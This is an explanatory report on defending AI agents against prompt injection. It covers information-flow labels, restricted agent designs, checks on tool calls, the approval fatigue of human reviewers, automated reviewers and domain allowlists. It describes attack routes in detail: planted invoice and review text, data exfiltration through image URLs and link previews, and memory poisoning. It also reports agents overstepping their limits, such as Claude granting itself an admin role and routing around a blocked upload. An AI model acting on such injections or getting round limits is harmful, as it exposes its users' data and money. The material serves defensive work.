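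FIDES applies information-flow control, a technique decades older than language models, to AI agents. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, then only B and C may read text based on both.

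Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies that use these labels. A tool call with consequences may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments rest on trusted data. A message may go out only if every recipient is on the reading list. The rule about readers limits what an attacker can learn by steering the agent, but it doesn't prevent the steering. Developers can loosen the rule about trust for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body of a message.

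Applied directly to an ordinary agent, these rules forbid every action with consequences after the agent reads a single email, because the whole conversation is then untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted fields behind variable names, as in Willison's pattern, while leaving trusted fields visible. The model might see the date and amount of a bank transaction but not the description that the other party wrote.

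When the main model needs information from a hidden text, FIDES can send the question to a quarantined model that can answer only in a restricted form. Costa and colleagues rank yes-or-no answers as carrying the least information, followed by choices from a fixed list and then free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting untrusted free text, because an attacker who controls the yes-or-no answer controls only a single bit. For the calendar request, the main model receives only the fact that an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model then extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model seeing its contents.

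On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and the suite's strongest standard attack, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent. With the hidden variables but no policies, 21 still succeeded because the model could open a variable and follow the instructions in it. Adding the policies reduced the number of successful injections to zero.

Two choices helped to produce that zero. The benchmark has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks use. They also discounted a few attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including some that altered text without changing which actions the agent took. The experiment shows that the policies work as intended when the labels are right.

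The policies cost the agent a large share of its normal work, even with no attack under way:

| Normal tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four workplaces, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same policies and 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or failing to use the quarantined model when it should have. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably do better.

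The rest of the loss is deliberate, and a better model won't remove it. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads along the way. It does in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A bill is such a file, and a label doesn't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like these the deepest open problem for this family of defences.

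Hiding text from the model also leads it to decide on partial evidence. In one task, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o could see the amounts but not the descriptions, judged a large transaction suspicious by its size alone, and changed the password. This broke no policy because the model had looked only at trusted data.

### Asking which passages matter

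RTBAS, a system from Carnegie Mellon University (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), deals with the contaminated conversation differently. It is based on the observation that most steps depend on only a small part of what the agent has read. Before each step, a program called a screener picks out the passages that the step needs, and the system combines their labels. The system then blanks out every passage with a stricter label than the combined one, and the main model chooses a tool call. If the combined label breaks the policy for that tool, the user has to approve the call.

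Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation and names the relevant passages. The other finds them using a small open model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly each word of the output depends on each part of the input. The blanking stops a screener's mistakes from becoming security failures. If the screener overlooks a hostile passage, that passage is blanked and the main model never sees it. If it marks too much as relevant, the user gets an unnecessary request for approval.

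The RTBAS evaluation used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. No user was present to approve calls, so the system skipped every call that needed approval. No attack that broke the policies succeeded. One injection escaped tracking because it sat in text the user had written, which carried a trusted label. Compared with an undefended agent, task completion under attack fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%. The banking tasks cost about twice as much and took about twice as long.

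Completion was much worse on the Slack tasks, falling to 22% and 33%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on its contents. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without a person's approval, so they regard refusing them as correct.

The defence therefore depends partly on how carefully the person reviews each request. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request the more they saw. A system that asks rarely therefore protects better than one that asks constantly, even if both cover the same actions. In a separate test of 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data, RTBAS asked for needless approval in 8% of cases with the language-model screener and 16% with the attention screener, compared with 30% when asking before every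 tool call, as OpenAI's custom GPTs did.

### Agents that can do less

FIDES and RTBAS are designed to keep the assistant general-purpose. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that such an assistant can offer reliable guarantees while it relies on today's kind of language model, and ask which narrower agents can. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

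| Pattern | What the developer builds | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results | The agent can't react to what an action returns |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Outside data can still fill in the contents of those calls |
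| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can falsify the answer about itself |
| Dual model | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Extracted values can be wrong |
| Code then execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Outside data can still alter the text that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has become, for example, a database query | The model can't refer back to the user's wording |

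Map-reduce suits part of the finance team's work. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent finds this month's invoices in a set of files and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads everything, an attacker can plant instructions in one file that make the model open other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, and the agent forwards the files identified as invoices. An attacker can then only get the hostile file forwarded to accounting, which they could also do by sending an invoice.

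The action selector is the most restrictive of the six and the easiest to reason about. A customer-service bot that can only link to the latest order or open a settings page cannot act on hostile text, because its actions never return text to it. However, it can do little more than match requests in ordinary language to a fixed set of actions.

Context minimisation protects against attacks by the user, whom the other patterns mostly treat as trusted. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to extract a huge discount. The system turns the question into a search for current offers, then deletes the customer's message so that the model doesn't see the added text when it writes its reply.

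Another way to narrow an agent is to divide it by application. In many systems, a single model holds the descriptions of every third-party app in one memory and passes data freely between them. *IsolateGPT* (2024) presents a system that runs each app in isolation. The paper reports that this protects against many security and privacy problems without loss of functionality, and suggests that others could add a permission system on top. For the finance team, isolation would keep one vendor's invoice reader out of another vendor's supplier database. It wouldn't help if a single accounting app both read the invoices and edited the bank records, because the source and the sink would be inside the same boundary.

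### Tests against attackers who know the design

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have judged most of these systems by static tests, the method that gave misleading results for marking and classifiers. They call the systems out-of-band defences, because the enforcement happens outside the model. They expect them to be harder to beat than a classifier, because an attacker can't persuade ordinary code and has to reach the goal through actions that the policy already allows. They set out to test this expectation.

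Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls and arguments. Progent is vulnerable because a language model writes the list from the user's request and may extend it as results come in. They ran it on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They paired the first eight user tasks in the banking, Slack and office workplaces with every attacker goal, and ran the whole study three times. Besides AgentDojo's standard attack, they wrote one that described the harmful action as a harmless step somebody had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would add it to the list.

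| Share of attacks that succeeded | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| *User tasks completed under attack* | *45.2%* | *27.1%* | *25.8%* |

The tailored attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging, but the test was weak. It used a single handwritten template, whereas the search that broke the classifiers kept revising its attempts. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. The office result doesn't show whether Progent works, because the small model ignored the injections there even without protection. Nobody tried an attack that used only permitted actions, which is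 the kind that should worry a defender most.

The protection also cut the number of tasks the agent completed to little more than half, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its researchers work for LaunchSafe, which uses this approach in its own products. The results are not direct evidence about CaMeL, FIDES or RTBAS, which work differently.

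Helper models of this kind also make the defences harder to evaluate. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to the defence, covers CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT uses a language model to plan the agent's steps in advance. *AutoDojo* reports its measured success rates against Progent and DRIFT as lower bounds, because its attacks were tuned against a different helper model from the one used in the final test. An attacker who could tune against the same helper model might succeed more often.

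*INFUSE* (2026), however, found that neither a simplified CaMeL nor an adapted Progent measurably improved security, while a defence inside the model did. It tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task in each condition. The simplified CaMeL left out the original's interpreter and quarantined model. It kept the idea of a policy based only on the user's request and used it to check the commands that the agent typed into a shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer. The paper warns against extending the result to every version of CaMeL. One likely reason for the failure is that a single shell command can do almost anything, which leaves a policy few separate arguments to check. Developers can't count on CaMeL's guarantee if they use its policy idea without its interpreter and quarantined model.

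### What hostile text can still do

Even a perfectly enforced plan takes some of its values from outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. An attacker who planted text in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but can rewrite the message that the boss receives. Which values matter depends on the task. For a finance team, an attacker who controls the body of a confirmation can cause embarrassment, but one who controls the amount of a payment can steal money.

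A policy can protect the important blanks, but someone has to write it. To test CaMeL against attacks that tamper with the details of a task, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) required values such as the recipient or the amount to come from trusted fields. It had to write policies for the benchmark's own actions and assign a trust label to each field of every tool's results. A company would have to do the same for its own tools and redo the work whenever one changed. Some values would also have no trusted source. If the amount due appears only on the invoice, a rule requiring a trusted amount would stop every payment unless the agent could get the figure elsewhere, such as from a purchase order.

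The CaMeL paper lists the need to write and maintain policies among the system's limitations, along with the fatigue of users who have to approve exceptions. Willison, who has spent two decades around application security, says he has trouble thinking through such rules himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems trust whatever the user types, which fails when the user has pasted in somebody else's prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. They add that FIDES's deployed form treats data with a missing label as trusted. One forgotten field would then leave the same vulnerability as having no policy, and nothing would alert the developer.

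None of these systems protects the person who reads the output. A quarantined model can summarise a hostile invoice as "Northgate Paper has moved to a new bank; please update its details by hand", and a clerk may do it, even though every label is correct and the agent has made no forbidden call. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this. Willison raised the problem in his original proposal, with the example of hostile text persuading a user to copy private data into a web page. He thought a model that warned users about such requests might be worth having, although he generally distrusts using AI to catch injections.

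An agent can also leak information through its behaviour. If it visits a website only when an account holds more than a certain sum, the site's owner learns something about the account from the visit, although the balance never left the company. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system. Costa and colleagues show that FIDES blocks direct flows of protected data, but an observer could still draw conclusions from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private, which they judged too restrictive.

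The separation can also break down between agents. Developers increasingly have a main agent hand parts of a job to sub-agents, and a sub-agent is a natural choice for the quarantined model because it can read forty hostile web pages and return a few structured facts. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page because the report came from inside the system. The main agent then trusts an injection that survives the summary more than it would have if it had read the page itself.

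The fix is to keep the label attached to the content as it passes between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a main agent working with a second agent that manages a database in which an attacker has planted text. Both agents receive the planted text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted in each of them, and it can't change what either one does next. This works only if every agent keeps the labels. If a sub-agent reports in plain text that Northgate Paper has changed banks, with no record that the claim came from an invoice, the main agent's policy has no label to check.

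## Checking what the model produces before anything acts on it

Labels can go missing between two agents, but the resulting tool call still contains a record number, an amount or a recipient, which ordinary code can check before the call runs. The check doesn't depend on what the model read or why it chose the action, so the same call gets the same result whether the model judged well, made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

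Programmers treat whatever a visitor types into a web form as untrusted, because the visitor may be an attacker. A model's output needs the same treatment, because once the model has read a hostile invoice, the attacker may have chosen any part of that output. Developers can easily overlook this, since the output comes from the company's own system and usually looks well formed.

### Old web flaws reached through a model

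In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe what happens when developers skip these checks. They argue that the weakness usually already exists in a database, web page or command tool that trusts its input, and that the model gives outsiders a new way to reach it.

One chatbot translated visitors' questions into database queries and ran them through an account that could read and change every table. A visitor without database access could ask for the list of users in plain English, and the model would write the query. DeepSeek's chat page displayed the model's answers as live HTML, so when a security researcher got the model to output a script, the page ran it and exposed the user's login token. Another company's chatbot looked up any order number a customer mentioned without checking whose order it was. It gave out strangers' email and delivery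 addresses, and because the order numbers followed a pattern, an attacker could guess more of them.

For their own experiment, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small concert-ticket site with an AI assistant whose only tool fetched any web address the model supplied. The same machine ran an administration service that could list and delete users. Outsiders couldn't connect to it, but the assistant could. In the direct attacks, the attacker typed into the chat. In the indirect attack, the attacker planted text in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert. Each model faced each attack ten times.

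| Successful attacks out of 10 | Direct: list users | Direct: delete a user | Planted review | Planted review, allowlist in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

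For the last column, the developers' instructions listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. No direct attack then worked on any model. The planted review still worked on Llama every time, using a claim that the administration address had been added to the list. No code checked the address against the list, so the restriction depended on the model following its instructions.

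The rise from 6 to 10 doesn't show that the list made Llama weaker, because the review used against the protected version contained an extra false claim. The zeros also need caution, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't refine their attacks against the newer models and ran each set of ten attempts in a single conversation, so the attempts weren't independent.

In the recommended repair, the model supplies only a concert's identifier. The application checks the identifier and builds the address itself, and separate restrictions on outgoing connections block anything that gets past the application.

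### A payment call passes through the checks

Suppose the accounts-payable assistant has read a genuine invoice from Northgate Paper and wants to draft a payment. The model's tool call, and what the code does with it, could look like this:

```
draft_payment(
    supplier = "S-2041",            # Northgate Paper
    invoice  = "NP-7719",
    amount   = 4860.00,
    currency = "GBP",
    note     = "Paper, September"
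)

1 format        five expected fields, no others            pass
2 type, range   amount is a number above 0; GBP is in use  pass
3 query         send IDs to the database as values         done
4 escaping      turn the note into harmless text           done
5 records       invoice is Northgate's, unpaid, and
                within this user's accounts                pass
6 limits        below 10,000 a payment, 50,000 a day       pass
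7 credential    may create drafts, may not release them    saved
```

A fixed format lists the fields that a call must contain, and the code rejects any call with missing or extra fields. The format can also leave out fields that an attacker could use. This one has no field for an account number because the code takes the account from the supplier database, so an attacker who fully controlled the model could choose the wrong supplier but couldn't enter a new account.

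The type and range checks reject a negative amount, a word where a number belongs, or a currency the company doesn't use. They catch many accidental errors, but they can't establish that the company owes £4,860.

The database lookup uses a parameterised query, so the database treats any SQL hidden in an invoice number as part of the number. This protection depends on a programmer having written the query. When the model writes the whole query, as it did in the chatbot that exposed its list of users, there is no fixed command to keep separate from the values. For such systems, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a program that parses each query and refuses destructive ones. The finance team can avoid the problem by giving the model a "find invoice by number" tool.

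Escaping the model's note protects the person who opens the payment screen. It replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that a browser displays as ordinary characters. The right replacement depends on where the text will be used. A note that is harmless on a web page could still cause trouble in a spreadsheet, which may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

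Next, the code confirms that the supplier and invoice exist and belong together, that the invoice is unpaid, and that this user may handle it. The user's identity must come from the login session, since an attacker could make the model fill in any name. The chatbot that gave out strangers' addresses lacked this check.

A spending limit caps the loss when all the earlier defences have failed. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so companies expect this and use fixed systems to cap the refunds. The cap needs to cover totals as well as single payments, because an attacker who controls the model can split a large payment into many small ones.

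The agent's credential, the key or password it uses to connect to another system, should permit only the task at hand. Security engineers call this least privilege. The assistant's credential lets it save a draft but not release money, so the bank's own software would refuse a release even if every earlier check had a bug. Least privilege also limits the damage from the confused deputy problem, because the agent has less authority to misuse.

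Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to live systems. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, gets a restricted key for each session, and that key can be revoked without affecting the user's login. Developers can't leave the choice of permissions to the agent. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it picked a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated reviewer stopped it.

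### A valid request that is still fraudulent

The hostile invoice contains an instruction to change Northgate's bank details. The resulting call includes a real supplier number and the attacker's real international account number, which has the correct format and valid check digits. The user may edit the supplier's record, the credential permits the update, and no money moves, so every check passes. The next payment call for Northgate also passes, because the code takes the account from the altered record.

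Stricter versions of the same checks wouldn't catch the fraud, because nothing in the conversation or the database shows that Northgate hasn't changed banks. The company needs a rule that checks the change against a source the attacker can't alter. The code can save the new details as pending and hold payments to Northgate until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived. The employee then confirms the change under their own login, on a screen the agent can't reach.

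The hold has to cover the phone number too. Otherwise, one invoice could change the number and a second could change the account, and the employee would phone the attacker. Payments also have to use the confirmed record, not the agent's memory. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian construct a scenario in which a malicious web page writes a false payment address into an assistant's long-term memory, and the address is still there when the user asks for payment instructions weeks later. The drawback of the rule is that a supplier that really has changed banks isn't paid until somebody makes the call.

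### How often people catch a bad request

The phone call works because the employee has a specific question and an independent way to answer it. Most approval prompts give the user neither. The agent displays its next action and waits for the user to click "allow", so security depends on how often users notice a bad action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier count. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither number proves carelessness. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many of those over taste, but the gap suggests that people look harder at a few substantial decisions than at many small ones.

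To measure mistakes directly, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The decline within sessions is still strong evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that Anthropic had already reported.

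Independent researchers have found that people miss bad requests even when they have only a few to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the finance team's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hostile note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

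Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
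| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Stating the consequence brought a further gain, but only 20 people used each screen, so the true difference could be zero. Reviewers using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. Reviewers in a real office would probably do worse, since violations there are rare and people get used to clicking "allow".

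Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved some harmless actions itself and sent all seven overreaching ones to the user, but users blocked only 54% of them.

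A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Of the 148 excess actions that went through, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. They may have wanted some of these actions, since a traveller might be glad of an unrequested $12 insurance policy. The study involved no attacker, so it measures how people react to an overeager agent rather than a hijacked one.

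In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice attacks on an agent. Their 303 participants worked with agents on realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of résumés, while the researchers corrupted what the agents read, remembered or did. Only 8.6% of participants noticed. Technical experts were often easier to deceive because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people programming with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing the agent's silent errors.

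People who tire of prompts also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them: in 80, the user had allowed every action in advance, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge, for example by displaying a routine-looking command that ran a hidden script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An "always allow" button makes this mistake permanent, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that it reduces fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do.

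### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that takes over most approvals. Actions that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder, run without review. For everything else, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade the second model to approve a bad action. It also removes tool results, so text from a hostile web page can't reach the second model that way.

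The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full process blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions while trying to help, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. The sample is small, so the 17% figure is quite uncertain.

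In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The finance team would face the same difficulty. If nobody has mentioned bank details, a reviewer has a good reason to block the update. If the user has typed "process today's invoices and update the supplier records", the reviewer has to decide whether that covers a new account, without being able to phone Northgate to check.

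The automated reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands planted for the paid testers, far more than the testers did. The London company Apollo Research then attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against three Claude models with the reviewer switched on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% succeeded without any permission checks. The evaluators had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model rather than on the defence they were testing. The same test gives clearer evidence about OpenAI's equivalent, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version. Yan reports that, in a separate benchmark called AmPermBench, automated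 permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

Claude Code now starts in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An automated reviewer is better than a tired person but worse than a careful one who checks the facts. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

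### Choosing between approval and hard limits

The case for human approval is that no set of rules covers every legitimate request. An employee may know that Northgate merged with another company last month, or that a duplicate payment needs a refund. Hard limits block unusual but legitimate requests along with attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as an automatic gate. It cut runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. When the monitor had access to only part of the agent's history and blocked whatever it couldn't assess, completion of legitimate tasks fell to about 77%.

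Hard limits work as well on the thousandth request as on the first, and nobody can get past them by persuasion. Anthropic adds that asking the user for approval makes sense only when the user can judge the action. A developer can usually read a shell command, but an office worker shouldn't have to, so Anthropic recommends an always-on boundary for office workers. A limit needs to cover every route to the same harm, because agents look for another way after a refusal. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

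*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) combines the two. Code first refuses the actions on a forbidden list, then permits the ones on a low-risk list, and sends only the remainder to a person. The developer sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. For the finance team, the result might be:

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
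| Look up a supplier or an invoice | Automatic, with a read-only credential | It changes nothing |
| Draft a payment that matches an unpaid invoice | Automatic, after the code checks and within the limits | Staff can delete a draft |
| Release a payment | A person, under their own login | Money is hard to recover, and the person can compare the payment with the order |
| Refund a duplicate payment | A person who can see the payment history | Each case is different |
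| Change a supplier's bank details | Hard hold until someone has phoned the supplier | A false request looks the same as a genuine one |
| Send the full supplier list outside the company | Always refused | None of the agent's tasks requires it |

This leaves staff with a few decisions a day, so each one is more likely to get real attention. The approval screen should show the original instruction, the exact recipient and amount, and where the data came from. The code has to run exactly the action the person approved. If the agent changes the amount afterwards, the person has to approve it again.

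## Restricting which internet domains the system may contact

The finance team's rules forbid the assistant from sending the supplier list outside the company. A check on the email tool enforces this for email, but the assistant can also send the list out in a web request that seems only to fetch a page or picture. Developers limit this channel with an allowlist of the domains (site names, such as northgatepaper.example) that the system may contact.

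### How a link or image carries data out

When a program requests a web page, it sends the site the whole address, and sites commonly record the addresses they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers use this to steal private data. They write hostile text that gets the model to build an address on their own site with the data added at the end, where ordinary sites put search terms. When the program requests that address, the attackers can read the data in the site's log. The attack works even if the site returns an error or a blank image, because the request has already delivered the data.

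Data can often leave without anyone clicking a link. If the model's answer includes an image, the page that displays the answer fetches the image automatically. Many chat programs also fetch linked pages to show a preview, and an agent with a web tool can request an address itself. The accounts-payable assistant, for example, could write a payment note containing a small logo whose address included the supplier list. When a clerk opened the note, the page would send the list to the server hosting the logo. Escaping the note before displaying it would stop this version of the attack.

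Automatic fetching also lets hostile text reach the model. To build a preview, software often copies a page's title and description into the model's context, where the user may never see them. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, call an attack through this text an implicit prompt injection. They set out to measure how often such attacks cause egress, which is network traffic that leaves a system.

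### How often a small model leaked a secret

Lan and colleagues at eBay built a test agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They placed a secret in its context and asked it each time to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared (the title, the description, the body or the link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

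The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 attack runs, or 88% (the abstract gives about 89%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer to the user looked normal, so a safety check of that answer alone would have missed the leak. A check on the tool call could still have caught it, because the request had to pass through the tool before it left.

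Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, because the model had to keep track of the pieces. According to the paper's table, the attack worked in about 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. But splitting also made each request look less suspicious. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the runs that sent the secret whole. The paper gives a figure of 16% for the first three requests together. That can't be right under its own definition, since those three include the first, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing requests across a whole session and limiting how many an agent can make.

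The defence tests that followed used a single combination, in which the instruction was in the body of a page that the agent reached directly and the secret was sent whole. Each defence had 30 runs.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
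| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist row has the clearest result. The model followed the hostile instruction every time, and ordinary code blocked every request. However, Lan and colleagues used an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list, so the result shows that an enforced list blocks unlisted domains. They acknowledge that it doesn't show what happens when the attacker can use a listed one. They also didn't test the list against redirects.

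The filters' zero results are harder to interpret. The suspicious-address filter blocked addresses containing certain words, including "collect", which appeared in the attack's address. The last two filters ran outside the model, so they shouldn't have changed how often it tried, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% and 0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model may have reformatted the secret or avoided random-looking strings while the filter was active, but the paper describes no way for the model to know about the filter. The warning alone and the warning with tags differ by only three runs, which could be chance.

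The 88% figure is also weak evidence about the strongest models. The secret was in plain view, the developer's instructions were minimal, and the model was small and old. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse because they follow instructions better, but they tested none, and CAISI's contest found no consistent link between capability and robustness. On the other hand, Lan and colleagues used simple attack texts and never revised them. The comparison between kinds of defence should apply to other models better than the percentages do, since a check in ordinary code blocks an unlisted domain whichever model requests it.

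### Where the list can sit

Developers can enforce an allowlist in three places, and each one covers requests that the others miss.

| Place | Requests it covers | Requests it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The code of the tool that fetches pages | Those the model makes through that tool | Those made by scripts the agent runs, and by the browser showing the answer |
| The browser, through a Content Security Policy | Images and other items that the page showing the answer loads | Those made by the agent's own server, and links the user clicks |
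| A network proxy, which relays outgoing traffic | Every connection from the machine behind it, including those made by scripts | Those made by the user's browser on another machine |

A domain check in the tool's code is the easiest to write and can use the most information about the task. For example, it can accept Northgate's domain only when the assistant is handling a Northgate invoice. But if the assistant can also run scripts, a script can bypass the check by opening its own connection.

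A Content Security Policy is a set of rules, sent with a web page, that tells the browser where the page may load things from. One rule, img-src, covers images. If it lists only the company's own domain, the browser won't fetch a logo from an attacker's site, even if the model's answer includes one. PromptArmor, an AI security company, advises Salesforce customers to block images from outside domains unless they need them.

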